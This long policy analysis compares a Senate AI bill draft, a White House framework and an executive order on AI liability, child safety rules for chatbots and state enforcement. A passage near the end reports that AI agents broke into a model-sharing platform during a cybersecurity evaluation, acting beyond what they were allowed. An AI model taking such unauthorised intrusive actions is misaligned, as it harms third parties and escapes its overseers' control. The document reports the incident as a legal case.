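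If the developer sold its model to makers of companion apps and knew that they often removed such instructions, it should have anticipated the change. The modification would then not be substantial, and the app company could probably get out of the Title VII case, leaving the developer to pay. This seems strange, since the app company made the decision that led to the injury. To win against the developer, the man would have to show that it could reasonably have built a model whose safeguards were harder to remove. He could still sue the app company for negligence under state law.

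If the modification was substantial, the developer would not be strictly liable for harm that the modification "solely caused". This exception does not apply to the design and warning claims, although a developer could make much the same argument by denying that it caused the injury.

The FTC or a state attorney general could also sue under Title I, but that title does not define "developer", so it is unclear whether the duty belongs to the company that made the model, the company that made the app or both. Title V makes it a crime to offer a chatbot that encourages suicide or self-injury if the company knows this or recklessly disregards it, with a fine of up to $100,000 per offence. This crime covers the case even though the victim is an adult. The app company's decision to remove the crisis-line instructions would be useful evidence for a prosecutor.

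The White House's framework would give the man no new claim. Its recommendation that AI services reduce the risk of self-harm covers only services that minors are likely to use. His state claims should survive because they rest on laws of general applicability. The developer might argue that the state was penalising it for the app company's conduct, but it would first have to show that this conduct was "unlawful". The White House doesn't say whether negligence alone qualifies.

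### A criminal who uses a model for fraud

Suppose a criminal uses an AI voice generator to imitate a woman's grandson and persuades her to send $20,000. All three documents would leave the criminal liable under existing fraud law. But fraudsters are hard to find and often have no money, so the practical issue is whether she can recover anything from the developer.

She could already sue the developer for negligence under state law. The developer would answer that it owed her no duty, because she was not its customer and a stranger committed the crime. Courts sometimes hold companies responsible for crimes the companies should have foreseen, but they are cautious, especially when the victim lost only money. The order would not affect her claim.

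Title I of the draft would not help her, because the duty of care protects users and the user here was the criminal. Title VII is more likely to help, because a victim does not need to have used the system or bought anything from the developer, and financial injury counts as harm. The criminal would be liable for intentionally misusing the system as a "deployer", a term that includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. The developer could also be liable, because the strict liability claim covers products that are dangerous when people misuse them in foreseeable ways.

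Impersonating relatives is a well-known type of fraud, so a company that sells voice generators would struggle to call it unforeseeable. For a design claim, the plaintiff could propose an alternative, such as requiring proof of the speaker's consent before a voice is copied. Her case would be much weaker if the criminal had used a general chatbot to write a convincing email. The developer could reply that people can write such emails without AI, and that no reasonable design would stop a chatbot from writing messages that look innocent.

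If a court found the criminal 90% responsible and the developer 10%, the developer would owe either $2,000 or the full $20,000, depending on how the court read the uncertain rule on joint liability. Few lawyers would take a case worth only $2,000, although the developer would have to pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees if she won.

If the criminal had found her through a fake advertisement on a social network, repealing Section 230 would also let her try to sue the network. She would need a separate legal basis, such as negligence in approving the advertisement.

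The White House framework would bar states from penalising the developer for the fraud. If Congress followed this recommendation, a state law that specifically made AI developers pay for their users' scams would almost certainly be invalid. An ordinary negligence claim is harder to classify. Negligence law applies generally, and the White House wants to preserve such laws "against AI developers and users", but using it here would make a developer pay for a third party's crime. The White House does not explain which recommendation should prevail. To address this kind of fraud, it recommends stronger law enforcement against impersonation scams, especially those aimed at older people, which might catch more criminals but would rarely get her money back.

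### Would liability discourage innovation?

Critics object to the draft's liability provisions more than to almost anything else in it. Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, calls the draft's ideas "innovation-constraining", "particularly on liability", and argues that the American "permissive by default" approach produced the gains of the internet economy. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* predicts that a "punitive liability regime" would "dramatically hinder AI development".

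It is an exaggeration to call most of Title VII "punitive." A victim has to prove carelessness for two of the four claims and a broken promise for a third. The word fits the fourth claim, strict liability, better because a developer could take every known precaution and still have to pay.

Others argue that heavy liability helps large companies. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong*, written about the December outline, predicts that start-ups would hesitate to release products and that losing the certainty of Section 230 would create "yet another barrier to entry". AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that state laws like Colorado's also favor large companies, which can more easily afford testing, lawyers and insurance.

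Blackburn's draft partly supports this objection. It limits certain duties to companies above a size that the FTC would set, but Titles I and VII have no such limit, so a student who releases a free model could face the same claims as Google. However, the rules on contracts would stop a large developer from using its bargaining power to make a start-up waive its rights, and a start-up that used a model as intended could usually leave the lawsuit. The objection is therefore stronger for small developers than for small deployers, unless the deployer relies on a developer that cannot pay.

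Supporters reply that companies will take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin says that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page case for the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, accuses companies of preferring to release products quickly and says that innovation and safety "are not mutually exclusive". The Transparency Coalition, quoted in the committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, says product liability already covers everything "from car brakes to aspirin".

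This reply is strongest for the negligence claims. A developer that knows its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm can add safeguards, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to do so promptly. Strict liability adds less incentive, because a careful developer has already taken the precautions worth taking. It would still compensate more victims, and it might persuade a company not to release a product whose dangers it cannot control. Supporters would consider withholding such a product a success, while critics would consider it the loss of innovation they predicted.

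### Whether existing law already reaches chatbots

Whether Title VII is needed depends partly on what legal recourse victims already have. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* says that consumers have "no clear path to accountability" when AI products cause harm. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that supporters of the bill see a "legal vacuum", while opponents warn that unclear liability rules could deter start-ups.

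People are already suing AI companies under existing law, so "vacuum" is too strong. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the company behind the companion app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge accepted that the app could be a product under state law for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, also alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

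In the Florida ruling, one trial judge allowed such a claim to continue. The ruling binds no other court and does not show that a victim would win. The companies and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host who had sued over false ChatGPT output saying he was accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the output had not believed it, and the host could not show that OpenAI had been negligent or had harmed him.

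In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn is encouraged by "landmark social media verdicts in California and New Mexico". These verdicts are weaker evidence about chatbots, because a social network mostly carries what other people write. They also came while Section 230 was still in force, which suggests that victims can sometimes beat technology companies in court without its repeal.

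Title VII would still settle in federal court that an AI system is a product, which lawyers now have to argue state by state, and it would let victims claim for purely financial losses. Developers could continue to argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot tells its users. Durbin and Hawley included a finding that their bill sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech". Blackburn's version leaves the findings out, but such a finding would not have bound a court.

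## Rules for protecting children

Blackburn and the White House agree more about children than about most other subjects. Both want AI services to identify minors, give parents controls, and reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Blackburn's draft would place much heavier requirements on companies, including a ban on AI companions for anyone under 18 and an age check for every chatbot user in the country. Trump's order set no such rules.

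### Social media, games and messaging apps

Title IV of the draft is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Sen. Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have promoted for years. It protects "minors", meaning anyone under 17, with some extra rules for "children" under 13. The bill text from Blackburn's office covers social networks and other services that mainly let users share their own content, as well as online video games, messaging apps and video streaming, if minors use them or are reasonably likely to. Email, ordinary text messaging, non-profits, schools, libraries and most news sites are exempt.

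The main rule is a duty of care over "design features", which are features that encourage minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more. Examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance. A platform would have to take reasonable care with such features to prevent and reduce seven kinds of harm to minors:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
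- depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
- physical violence, and online harassment severe enough to affect a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

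The harm must be foreseeable and the feature must have contributed to it, as with the duty on chatbot developers in Title I. Suppose a video app sends a 14-year-old notifications throughout the night, and she keeps waking up to watch. Compulsive use can include use that significantly disrupts sleep, so the company would have to consider silencing the notifications. If she searched for videos about dieting, the company would not have to stop her, because Title IV does not require platforms to block what minors deliberately look for.

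Other duties would begin once a platform knows that a user is a minor, or should have realised it from the circumstances. The platform would have to give that user its most protective settings by default, though a parent could loosen them. These settings would limit who can contact the minor, hide personal data, restrict location sharing and curb features that encourage compulsive use. Minors could also turn off personalised recommendations and see posts in chronological order.

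Parents of anyone under 17 could view the child's account settings, restrict purchases, and see and limit the time spent on the platform. Only parents of children under 13 could change the privacy and account settings, and for those children the parental tools would be on from the start. The platform would have to tell young users which controls were in effect, but would not have to show parents a child's messages or search history.

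Platforms could not do market or product research on children under 13, and they would need a parent's consent to do it on users aged 13 to 16.

Adults would get the choice of feed too. A platform that ranks posts using data people did not give it for that purpose, such as their browsing history, would have to tell its users and let them switch easily to a feed that does not. Blackburn's summary describes the alternative as one that does not rely on "user-specific data", but under the bill text it could still use data people had deliberately provided, such as their search terms and the accounts they follow. Platforms could not charge more for the alternative feed.

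KOSA's sponsors wrote it for social media, and the draft would do little to extend it to AI. Ariel Fox Johnson, the digital policy consultant, told Duball she was not surprised that the draft includes KOSA, because the dangers to children are "no less great" on AI services. But a stand-alone chatbot is probably not a covered platform, because it is not a forum for users' content. A social network with a built-in chatbot would be covered, and a companion app might be too if its users publish characters for one another.

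### Chatbots and AI companions

Title V, the GUARD Act, protects everyone under 18. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. If a company's age check showed that a user was a minor, the company would have to bar that user from any companion it offers, even with a parent's approval.

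The age check would apply to all chatbots, including those that are not companions. On the day the rules took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing account until the user provided proof of age. New users would have to prove their age when they signed up, and companies would have to repeat the checks periodically. A company could ask for government-issued identification or use another commercially reasonable method that can "reliably and accurately" determine whether someone is an adult. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough.

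Title V would require chatbot companies to check users' ages, but the result matters mainly for companion chatbots. It would not require a company to treat minors differently when they use an ordinary chatbot. An adult who wanted help with a spreadsheet would still have to prove their age, even to a company that offers no companion.

Every chatbot would also have to state that it is an AI system at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. It could not claim to be human or a licensed professional, and it would have to tell users to consult a professional for medical, legal, financial or psychological advice.

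Title V makes it a crime to offer a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. It also makes it a crime to offer one that poses "a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" to take part in sexually explicit conduct or to make images of it. For both crimes, the company must know about the problem or recklessly disregard it, and the maximum fine is $100,000 per offence.

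The words "a risk" make the sexual offence very broad. If a developer's tests show that its safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts, it knows its chatbot poses some risk. A prosecutor would probably not charge a company for that alone, but the wording would allow it, and this could make thorough testing legally risky. A company that broke the rules on accounts, age checks or companions could face a separate civil penalty, also up to $100,000 per violation.

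### What the White House recommends instead

The White House puts nearly all its proposals on children in one chapter of the framework. It does not define "minor", say who would enforce the proposals or suggest any penalties.

| Measure | The draft | The framework |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Government ID or another reliable method, for every chatbot user | "Commercially reasonable" checks, such as parental attestation, on AI services that minors are likely to use |
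| AI companions | Ban for under-18s | No ban |
| Sexual exploitation and self-harm | Criminal fines, plus duties of care for chatbots and platforms | Unspecified features that reduce the risks |
| Parental controls | Settings, purchases and screen time, on covered platforms | Privacy settings, screen time, content exposure and account controls |
| Children's data | Limits on market research; a feed without tracking data | Confirmation that existing privacy law applies to AI |
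| Reminders that a chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | None |

The two differ most on age checks. Parental attestation means a parent confirms the user's age. It is cheap and doesn't require adults to hand over identification, but it works only if the service already suspects the user is young. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 would have no reason to involve a parent, unless a parent had set up the phone or the account.

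The White House framework gives parental attestation only as an example, so Congress could choose a stricter way to check ages and still follow the framework, provided it was "privacy protective". Both the framework and Blackburn's draft use the phrase "commercially reasonable", but the draft also requires the method to be reliable and accurate, which would probably rule out relying on a parent's word.

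The framework's checks would apply to AI services "likely to be accessed by minors". In *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*, Duball takes this phrase as a sign that the administration may accept a "knowledge standard", a rule that depends on what a company knows about its users' ages. The phrase is weak evidence of that, because it describes a service's likely audience, and a company can know that teenagers use its chatbot without knowing which users they are. KOSA uses both tests, likely audience to decide which platforms it covers and knowledge to decide which users get the safeguards.

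The White House would go further than Blackburn in two respects. It wants parents to be able to control what their children see, which is not among KOSA's parental tools. It also wants Congress to affirm that existing child privacy protections limit the collection of data for training AI models and for targeted advertising. Titles IV and V do not deal with training. But the main federal law on children's privacy covers only children under 13, so confirming that it applies to AI would do little for teenagers.

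### A 15-year-old with two apps

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a general chatbot for homework and then downloads a companion app with a character who acts as her boyfriend.

Trump's order would not change either company's legal duties to her. If she lived in California, for example, the state's rules on companion chatbots would still protect her unless federal lawyers persuaded a court to strike them down.

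Under Blackburn's draft, the company behind the homework chatbot would freeze her account until she proved her age. Many 15-year-olds have no driving licence or passport. If the company relied on such documents, she could lose access to a chatbot she was legally free to use, because Title V does not explain how to treat users whose age the company cannot verify. If she passed the check, she could keep using the chatbot, with a reminder every half hour that she was talking to a machine. The developer would owe her the duty of care in Title I. KOSA's parental tools probably would not apply, so her parents would get no new controls over the chatbot unless the FTC required some under Title I.

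A companion app would have to turn away an underage girl. If she got in with her adult sister's identification, the company would not necessarily have broken the ban, which applies only when the age check "determines" that a user is a minor. It could still be liable for a poor check. If the app's character then pressed her for sexual images, a prosecutor could charge the company for knowing about or ignoring that risk to minors, whether or not it knew her age.

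If Congress followed the White House framework and chose parental attestation, a parent would confirm the age of a girl who wanted to use an AI companion and another app. Each app would need features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. She could then use the companion unless her parents blocked it, whereas Blackburn wants Congress to make that decision for every family. If she told both apps that she was an adult, her parents might never learn that she used them.

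### Free speech and the duty of care

Some civil liberties groups argue that KOSA's duty of care may violate the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). A platform cannot know in advance which posts about dieting will contribute to an eating disorder. If it could be liable for recommending one that does, its safest course would be to stop recommending any posts on the subject to teenagers, including those by people who have recovered. This would suppress lawful speech even without a government order to remove it.

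KOSA's sponsors tried to answer this in the text. The duty concerns the design of a platform. Minors can still search for what they like, and platforms need not keep them from information about preventing the listed harms. The government could not enforce the duty based on the viewpoints users express. Blackburn compares the duty with the rules that require makers and operators of planes, restaurants and coffee pots to prevent foreseeable harm, and she calls Big Tech "the one exception."

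The sponsors' answer is convincing for autoplay and late-night notifications, which keep a teenager watching regardless of the content. It is weaker for recommendation systems. KOSA counts these as design features, but unlike the design of a coffee pot, they involve choosing content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, at least when the platform applies its own content rules. A court might therefore uphold the duty for some features and reject it for others.

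Another objection to KOSA is that companies already protect teenagers voluntarily. Instagram, for example, makes teenagers' accounts private by default. The Congressional Research Service points out that no federal law requires such safeguards, so companies could drop them. It also cites a study which found that some of the safeguards did not work as described. However, it notes that KOSA's requirements, such as hiring outside auditors, might raise platforms' costs.

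### Privacy and age checks

KOSA does not require platforms to verify anyone's age or collect new data about it. Its sponsors can fairly cite this when critics say it would make people show identification to use social media. But a platform could be liable if it should have realised that a user was 14, so some companies might check ages anyway, as the Congressional Research Service warns. Others might apply the safeguards to all users.

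The GUARD Act relies mainly on age checks. Under the version in Blackburn's draft, nobody could use a chatbot without an account and proof of age. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and abusive partners, and some would stop if they thought the company knew who they were. The company or its contractor would also hold identity documents that hackers might want.

To limit the danger, Title V would allow companies to collect only the data they need to check ages or comply with the rules. They would have to encrypt the data when they transmit it, and could not sell it or keep it longer than necessary. Duball reports that the FTC recently encouraged age verification while promising not to enforce against some of the data practices involved, which makes these limits more important. The limits would reduce the damage from a breach, but they could not undo the theft of data such as passport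 scans.

Critics also worry that minors would lose access to chatbots. In The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, the digital-rights group EFF predicts that companies facing large fines would "restrict access, limit features, or block minors entirely". The draft's definition of a companion makes this plausible. A general chatbot that jokes with users and comforts them arguably "facilitates" emotional interaction, so a cautious company might block everyone under 18, including those who use it for homework. The Record also reports that people would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion, but this overstates the burden because the bill requires periodic checks.

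Both sides can cite a Supreme Court decision. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their users' ages. But that law covers material states may keep from minors, and most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a 15-year-old to read. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because minors have free-speech rights too. A chatbot company would probably rely on *Brown*, although courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words.

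The sponsors reply that chatbots have already done serious harm and that companies will not fix the problem themselves. They cite sexual conversations with minors and the suicides of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose mother brought the Florida lawsuit. "I'm done with 'trust us'," Blumenthal said in his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary*. Josh Hawley, the GUARD Act's lead sponsor, said "no amount of profit" justifies harming a child, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*.

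These cases are a good reason to regulate AI companions, which some teenagers use for hours a day. They are a weaker reason to check the age of every adult who uses a general chatbot. Raine used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and the draft would have let him keep using it as a minor as long as it did not count as a companion. For someone in his position, the duty of care and the criminal ban on encouraging suicide would matter more than the age check.

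A privacy group and an industry group both criticised Blackburn's approach when Duball asked about it. Calli Schroder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the draft is an attempt to please both the president and people worried about AI's harms, and that it "enshrines industry interests". She was speaking about the whole draft, and her complaint fits the children's titles poorly, since Hawley says the industry lobbied hard against the GUARD Act. Brian McMillan of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took no position on the draft. He called youth safety and transparency "important shared goals" but warned against "unworkable provisions" that hinder innovation or raise "serious constitutional questions".

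### KOSA and the GUARD Act as separate bills

The Senate passed KOSA 91–3 in July 2024, but the bill stalled in the House over First Amendment concerns, and House members worked on their own version. When they revised it in June 2026, Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

The House passed its version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, as part of a package called the KIDS Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Instead of imposing a duty of care, it would require platforms to adopt "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other restricted products, and financial deception. It does not cover eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression,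 anxiety or compulsive use. Those harms are the most likely to lead platforms to judge lawful posts, so leaving them out makes the House version easier to defend in court, but it also removes much of what KOSA's supporters most wanted to prevent.

The House version is tougher in some other ways, such as its detailed controls over private messages, which the Senate bill lacks. EFF remained opposed despite the changes, and in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, McKinney (2026) urged the Senate to reject a package that in EFF's view "seeks to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging".

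On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a version of KOSA that keeps the duty of care. It covers the same kinds of service and mostly the same harms as Title IV of Blackburn's draft. The committee also approved a measure that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" so that parents could manage their children's use of chatbots, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). That measure is closer to the White House's idea of parental control than to the GUARD Act's ban.

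The GUARD Act has moved through the Senate separately. The Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April, after rewriting it. The new text in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) answers several of the objections to Title V, which Blackburn had copied from the original bill in March:

- Only people who use AI companions would need an account and an age check.
- A companion would have to simulate a "sustained interpersonal relationship" or emotional interaction, and also show affection, discuss the user's emotional disclosures or play a persistent character.
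- Companies could confirm that someone is an adult through a bank, an app store or the account on the person's phone, so they would not need to see the identification themselves.
- Chatbots would have to identify themselves as AI only at the start of a conversation.
- The crime of encouraging self-harm would protect only minors, while the maximum fines would rise to $250,000.

Under the rewritten GUARD Act, an adult would not have to prove their age to get a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet. A 15-year-old could use a homework chatbot without an age check but would still lose access to AI companions. Senator Blackburn co-sponsors the GUARD Act, so she might accept the same changes in her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

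The rewritten GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May. As of December 2026, the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it or on the Senate's version of KOSA, and the House and Senate have not settled their dispute over the duty of care.

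## What state attorneys general could still enforce

Blackburn's draft would "preserve the authority of state attorneys general" over child protection and AI developers' liability, PYMNTS reported. State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws, such as bans on false advertising. Congress can also let them sue companies under a federal statute, as it did in 1998 for children's online privacy. A bill can give them new grounds to sue under federal law while overriding the state laws they already enforce, so a promise to preserve their authority means little until it is clear which laws they could enforce.

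The draft would let attorneys general sue under several of its titles and would leave most state law in place. The White House framework would let them enforce only state laws, mainly those that apply generally. Trump's order gives them nothing new to enforce and directs federal lawyers to challenge some existing state laws.

### Suing under the draft

The summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says state attorneys general can enforce Title VII, on product liability, and Title XIV, on labelling AI-generated content. Its entry for Title IV does not mention them, but KOSA, the source of that title, lets them sue. They could also enforce the duty of care in Title I and parts of Title V, which covers chatbots and minors.

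The earlier bills set out the procedure, although Title IV may differ from KOSA in some details.

| | KOSA (Title IV) | GUARD Act (Title V) | AI LEAD Act (Title VII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf the state sues | Its residents | Its residents | "Individuals" |
| What it can obtain | Court orders, damages, restitution | Court orders | Court orders, damages, restitution, legal fees |
| Where it can sue | Federal or state court | Federal or state court | Federal court |
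| Notice to a federal agency | Yes, to the FTC | No | No |
| Effect of a pending federal case | Blocks new state cases over the same violation | None stated | None stated |

Under the KOSA text from the U.S. Congress, a state would sue as *parens patriae*, meaning as the guardian of its residents, so families would not have to bring their own cases. State law would determine how the state distributes any money it wins. The attorney general would have to send the FTC written notice and a copy of the complaint before filing or, if that was not feasible, on the day of filing. The FTC could then join the case, move it from state to federal court, and appeal.

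If the FTC had sued a company, no state could start a KOSA case against that company over the same violation until the federal case ended. States could continue cases they had already filed and could still bring new ones under their own laws.

KOSA would also let only the FTC enforce its broadest rule, the duty of care. State attorneys general could enforce the requirements on safeguards, disclosures and audits, but they could not treat a breach of the duty of care as grounds for liability under state law. An attorney general who thought autoplay was harming teenagers would therefore have to find a breach of a more specific rule, such as the one on default settings, or bring a state case that did not depend on the federal duty.

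The AI LEAD Act has far fewer conditions. Under the U.S. Senate text, a state need not notify anyone, and a pending federal case would not stop it from suing. It could recover money "on behalf of individuals", who would not have to live in the state, so an attorney general might try to seek money for a chatbot's users nationwide. A state could also sue over an unlawful contract term, such as one that makes users give up their right to go to court.

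However, only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties under the AI LEAD Act. A state would have to prove that people suffered harm before it could recover money for them. State consumer protection laws often allow a penalty for each violation, without proof of anyone's losses. In California the maximum under the main statute is usually $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large for an app with a million users. State attorneys general would therefore still want their states' own laws even if Congress enacted Title VII.

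Title V would give state attorneys general less power. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints the original GUARD Act alongside the committee's rewrite. Both versions let states seek only court orders, not fines, so EFF misread the bill when it warned that "every state AG" could enforce its fines of up to $100,000. The original lets states sue over any "violation of this Act", which arguably includes the new crime of offering a chatbot that encourages suicide. The rewrite limits state cases to the rules on accounts, age checks, disclosures and companions.

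Cantwell's bill, the source of Title XIV, would let attorneys general and the owners of labelled content sue companies that misuse that content, according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary. They could seek compensation, a court order or a declaration of their rights in any competent court.

### Enforcing state law

The draft's savings clauses would let attorneys general keep enforcing most current state laws. Latham & Watkins advises companies to assume that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a federal law expressly preempts them or a court rules otherwise.

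The White House would leave in place only generally applicable state laws and state AI laws that are not unduly burdensome. An attorney general could still sue a company that lied about its chatbot, but might be unable to enforce a law written specifically for chatbots.

The White House framework calls for new federal rules, such as age checks, but does not say whether states or a federal agency would enforce them. Congress could therefore let state attorneys general enforce these rules without contradicting the framework. If Congress followed the framework without giving attorneys general that power, they could no longer enforce some state laws and would have no new federal rules to enforce.

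In *Quick React*, Ben Winters (2026) of the Consumer Federation of America objects most strongly to the recommendation that states should not penalise developers for other people's crimes. Winters calls it a "MASSIVE red flag" because penalising developers is one of the few ways to enforce the law against AI-driven scams and deepfakes. States could still prosecute the scammers, but they are much harder to find than developers.

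The order works against state enforcement more directly. When Trump signed it, David Sacks said it gave the president "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations", as Duball reports. The task force's lawsuits and the conditions on federal grants could stop an attorney general from enforcing a state AI law, but neither prevents an ordinary consumer protection case.

### A companion app that harmed minors

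In a hypothetical case, an attorney general obtains chat logs in which a companion app sent sexual messages to 200 teenagers in the state. The company had advertised the app as safe for teenagers, and a state statute requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for minors.

Under the order, the state attorney general could sue in state court for false advertising and for violating the chatbot statute. The Justice Department might support the company's challenge to that statute, perhaps on free-speech grounds, and the order's exemption for child-safety laws would not prevent this. The department would have much more trouble challenging the advertising law, which applies to every business.

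If Congress enacted the draft, the attorney general could bring the same two claims and several new ones. Title VII would let the state bring a federal case for damages on the teenagers' behalf, including for emotional distress. Under Title V, the state could ask a court to order proper age checks and an end to minors' access. It could also claim under Title I that the developer had failed to prevent foreseeable harm. KOSA probably would not cover the app.

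In the Title VII case, the state might have less time to sue than the teenagers. The AI LEAD Act allows four years from when the person suing discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. It pauses that period for minors until they turn 18, but only in cases they bring themselves. The bill does not specify whether a teenager could still sue after the state had won or settled a case on the same facts.

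Under the framework, the attorney general should still be able to bring the false advertising claim, but might not be able to enforce the chatbot statute. The federal government might enforce new rules against the company, but the attorney general could only refer the evidence to whichever agency Congress had chosen. The recommendation about third parties would not protect the company, since its own chatbot sent the messages. It might protect a developer if an adult had used its image generator to make sexual pictures of the same teenagers.

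### What attorneys general have said and done

Attorneys general of both parties have repeatedly asked Congress not to override state law. In November 2025, 36 of them opposed adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In a February 2026 letter to Blackburn and others, 40 state and territorial attorneys general endorsed the Senate's version of KOSA and opposed the House's, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General Urges Congress to Advance Senate Kids Online* (2026). Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill* reports that they objected to the House bill's "expansive preemption clause". Rob Bonta, who signed for California, wanted a national law that did not preempt his state's "own robust laws", the California Attorney General's Office (2026) said.

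Another bipartisan group of attorneys general, led by Tennessee, Connecticut, Hawaii and Ohio, opposed the KIDS Act, the House's package of children's bills. The Georgia Attorney General's Office explained that the package would preempt state laws on social media, obscenity, gaming platforms and AI chatbots. Rep. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promoted it as allowing state attorneys general to enforce "the entire Act", but in exchange they would lose the ability to enforce some of their own states' laws.

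The refusal suggests that the attorneys general care more about keeping state law than about gaining the power to bring federal cases, though they also wanted the bill to include a duty of care. Forty of them supported KOSA even though they could not enforce its duty of care themselves. They may have thought it enough that the FTC could enforce the duty and that states could pass stricter laws. The September letter asking Congress for an AI framework showed that they do not all oppose federal regulation.

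States have also gone to court. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm and exposed children to sexual content. Both states relied largely on consumer protection law, so the White House's exception for generally applicable laws should protect cases like these.

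California's lawsuit against OpenAI would be a harder case under the framework. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If Congress had adopted the framework, OpenAI could argue that testing a model is part of developing it, which states may not regulate. California could answer that a general law against endangering others also applies to AI laboratories. OpenAI could not easily blame a third party, because the agents were its own.

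Title VII of Blackburn's draft would add little to a case like California's, because it lets states recover money only on behalf of individuals, and the most obvious victim in that case was a company.

### Would fifty enforcers recreate the patchwork?

AI companies that want a single national set of rules have reason to object to state enforcement even of federal law. "Reasonable care" has no precise meaning, and fifty attorneys general could each interpret it differently. Most are elected, and suing a technology company attracts attention. A company might settle with one state by agreeing to a safeguard, only for another state to demand a different one. It would probably follow the strictest interpretation everywhere.

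The objection is weaker than the one against fifty different laws. Attorneys general can bring cases, but judges decide what a federal statute means, and appeals courts can settle disagreements. The 1998 children's privacy law has worked this way for decades, with rules on notice and pending cases much like KOSA's. In 2019 the FTC and New York used it together to obtain $170 million from Google and YouTube. KOSA also reduces the risk of conflicting interpretations by leaving enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC and requiring states to consider the agency's guidance on when a platform should know that a user is a minor.

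The objection is stronger against Title VII, which would apply an equally open-ended standard without any of that coordination. Several states could sue over the same chatbot at once while the Justice Department pursued its own case. Blackburn could fix much of this by copying KOSA's rules on notice and pending cases into Title VII.

Supporters of state enforcement answer that a single federal enforcer may lack the staff or the willingness to act. Winters argues that fighting AI scams requires more money for federal and state consumer protection agencies, and that the administration has "done nothing but cut and hamstring them". This is overstated, since the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. But the FTC also polices mergers, fraud and privacy across the economy, and its priorities change with the president.

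The Justice Department, which alone could collect Title V's fines, has already sided with xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban. If it chose not to enforce Title V, states could still ask courts to make companies comply. States could not do the same for KOSA's duty of care, which only the FTC could enforce.

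## Copyright, model testing and political bias

Blackburn says her draft would write Trump's AI policy into law, but parts of it conflict with the White House's recommendations. The draft would settle the copyright dispute over AI training in favour of copyright owners, make developers of the largest models take part in federal safety tests, and require outside audits for political bias.

### Training on copyrighted works

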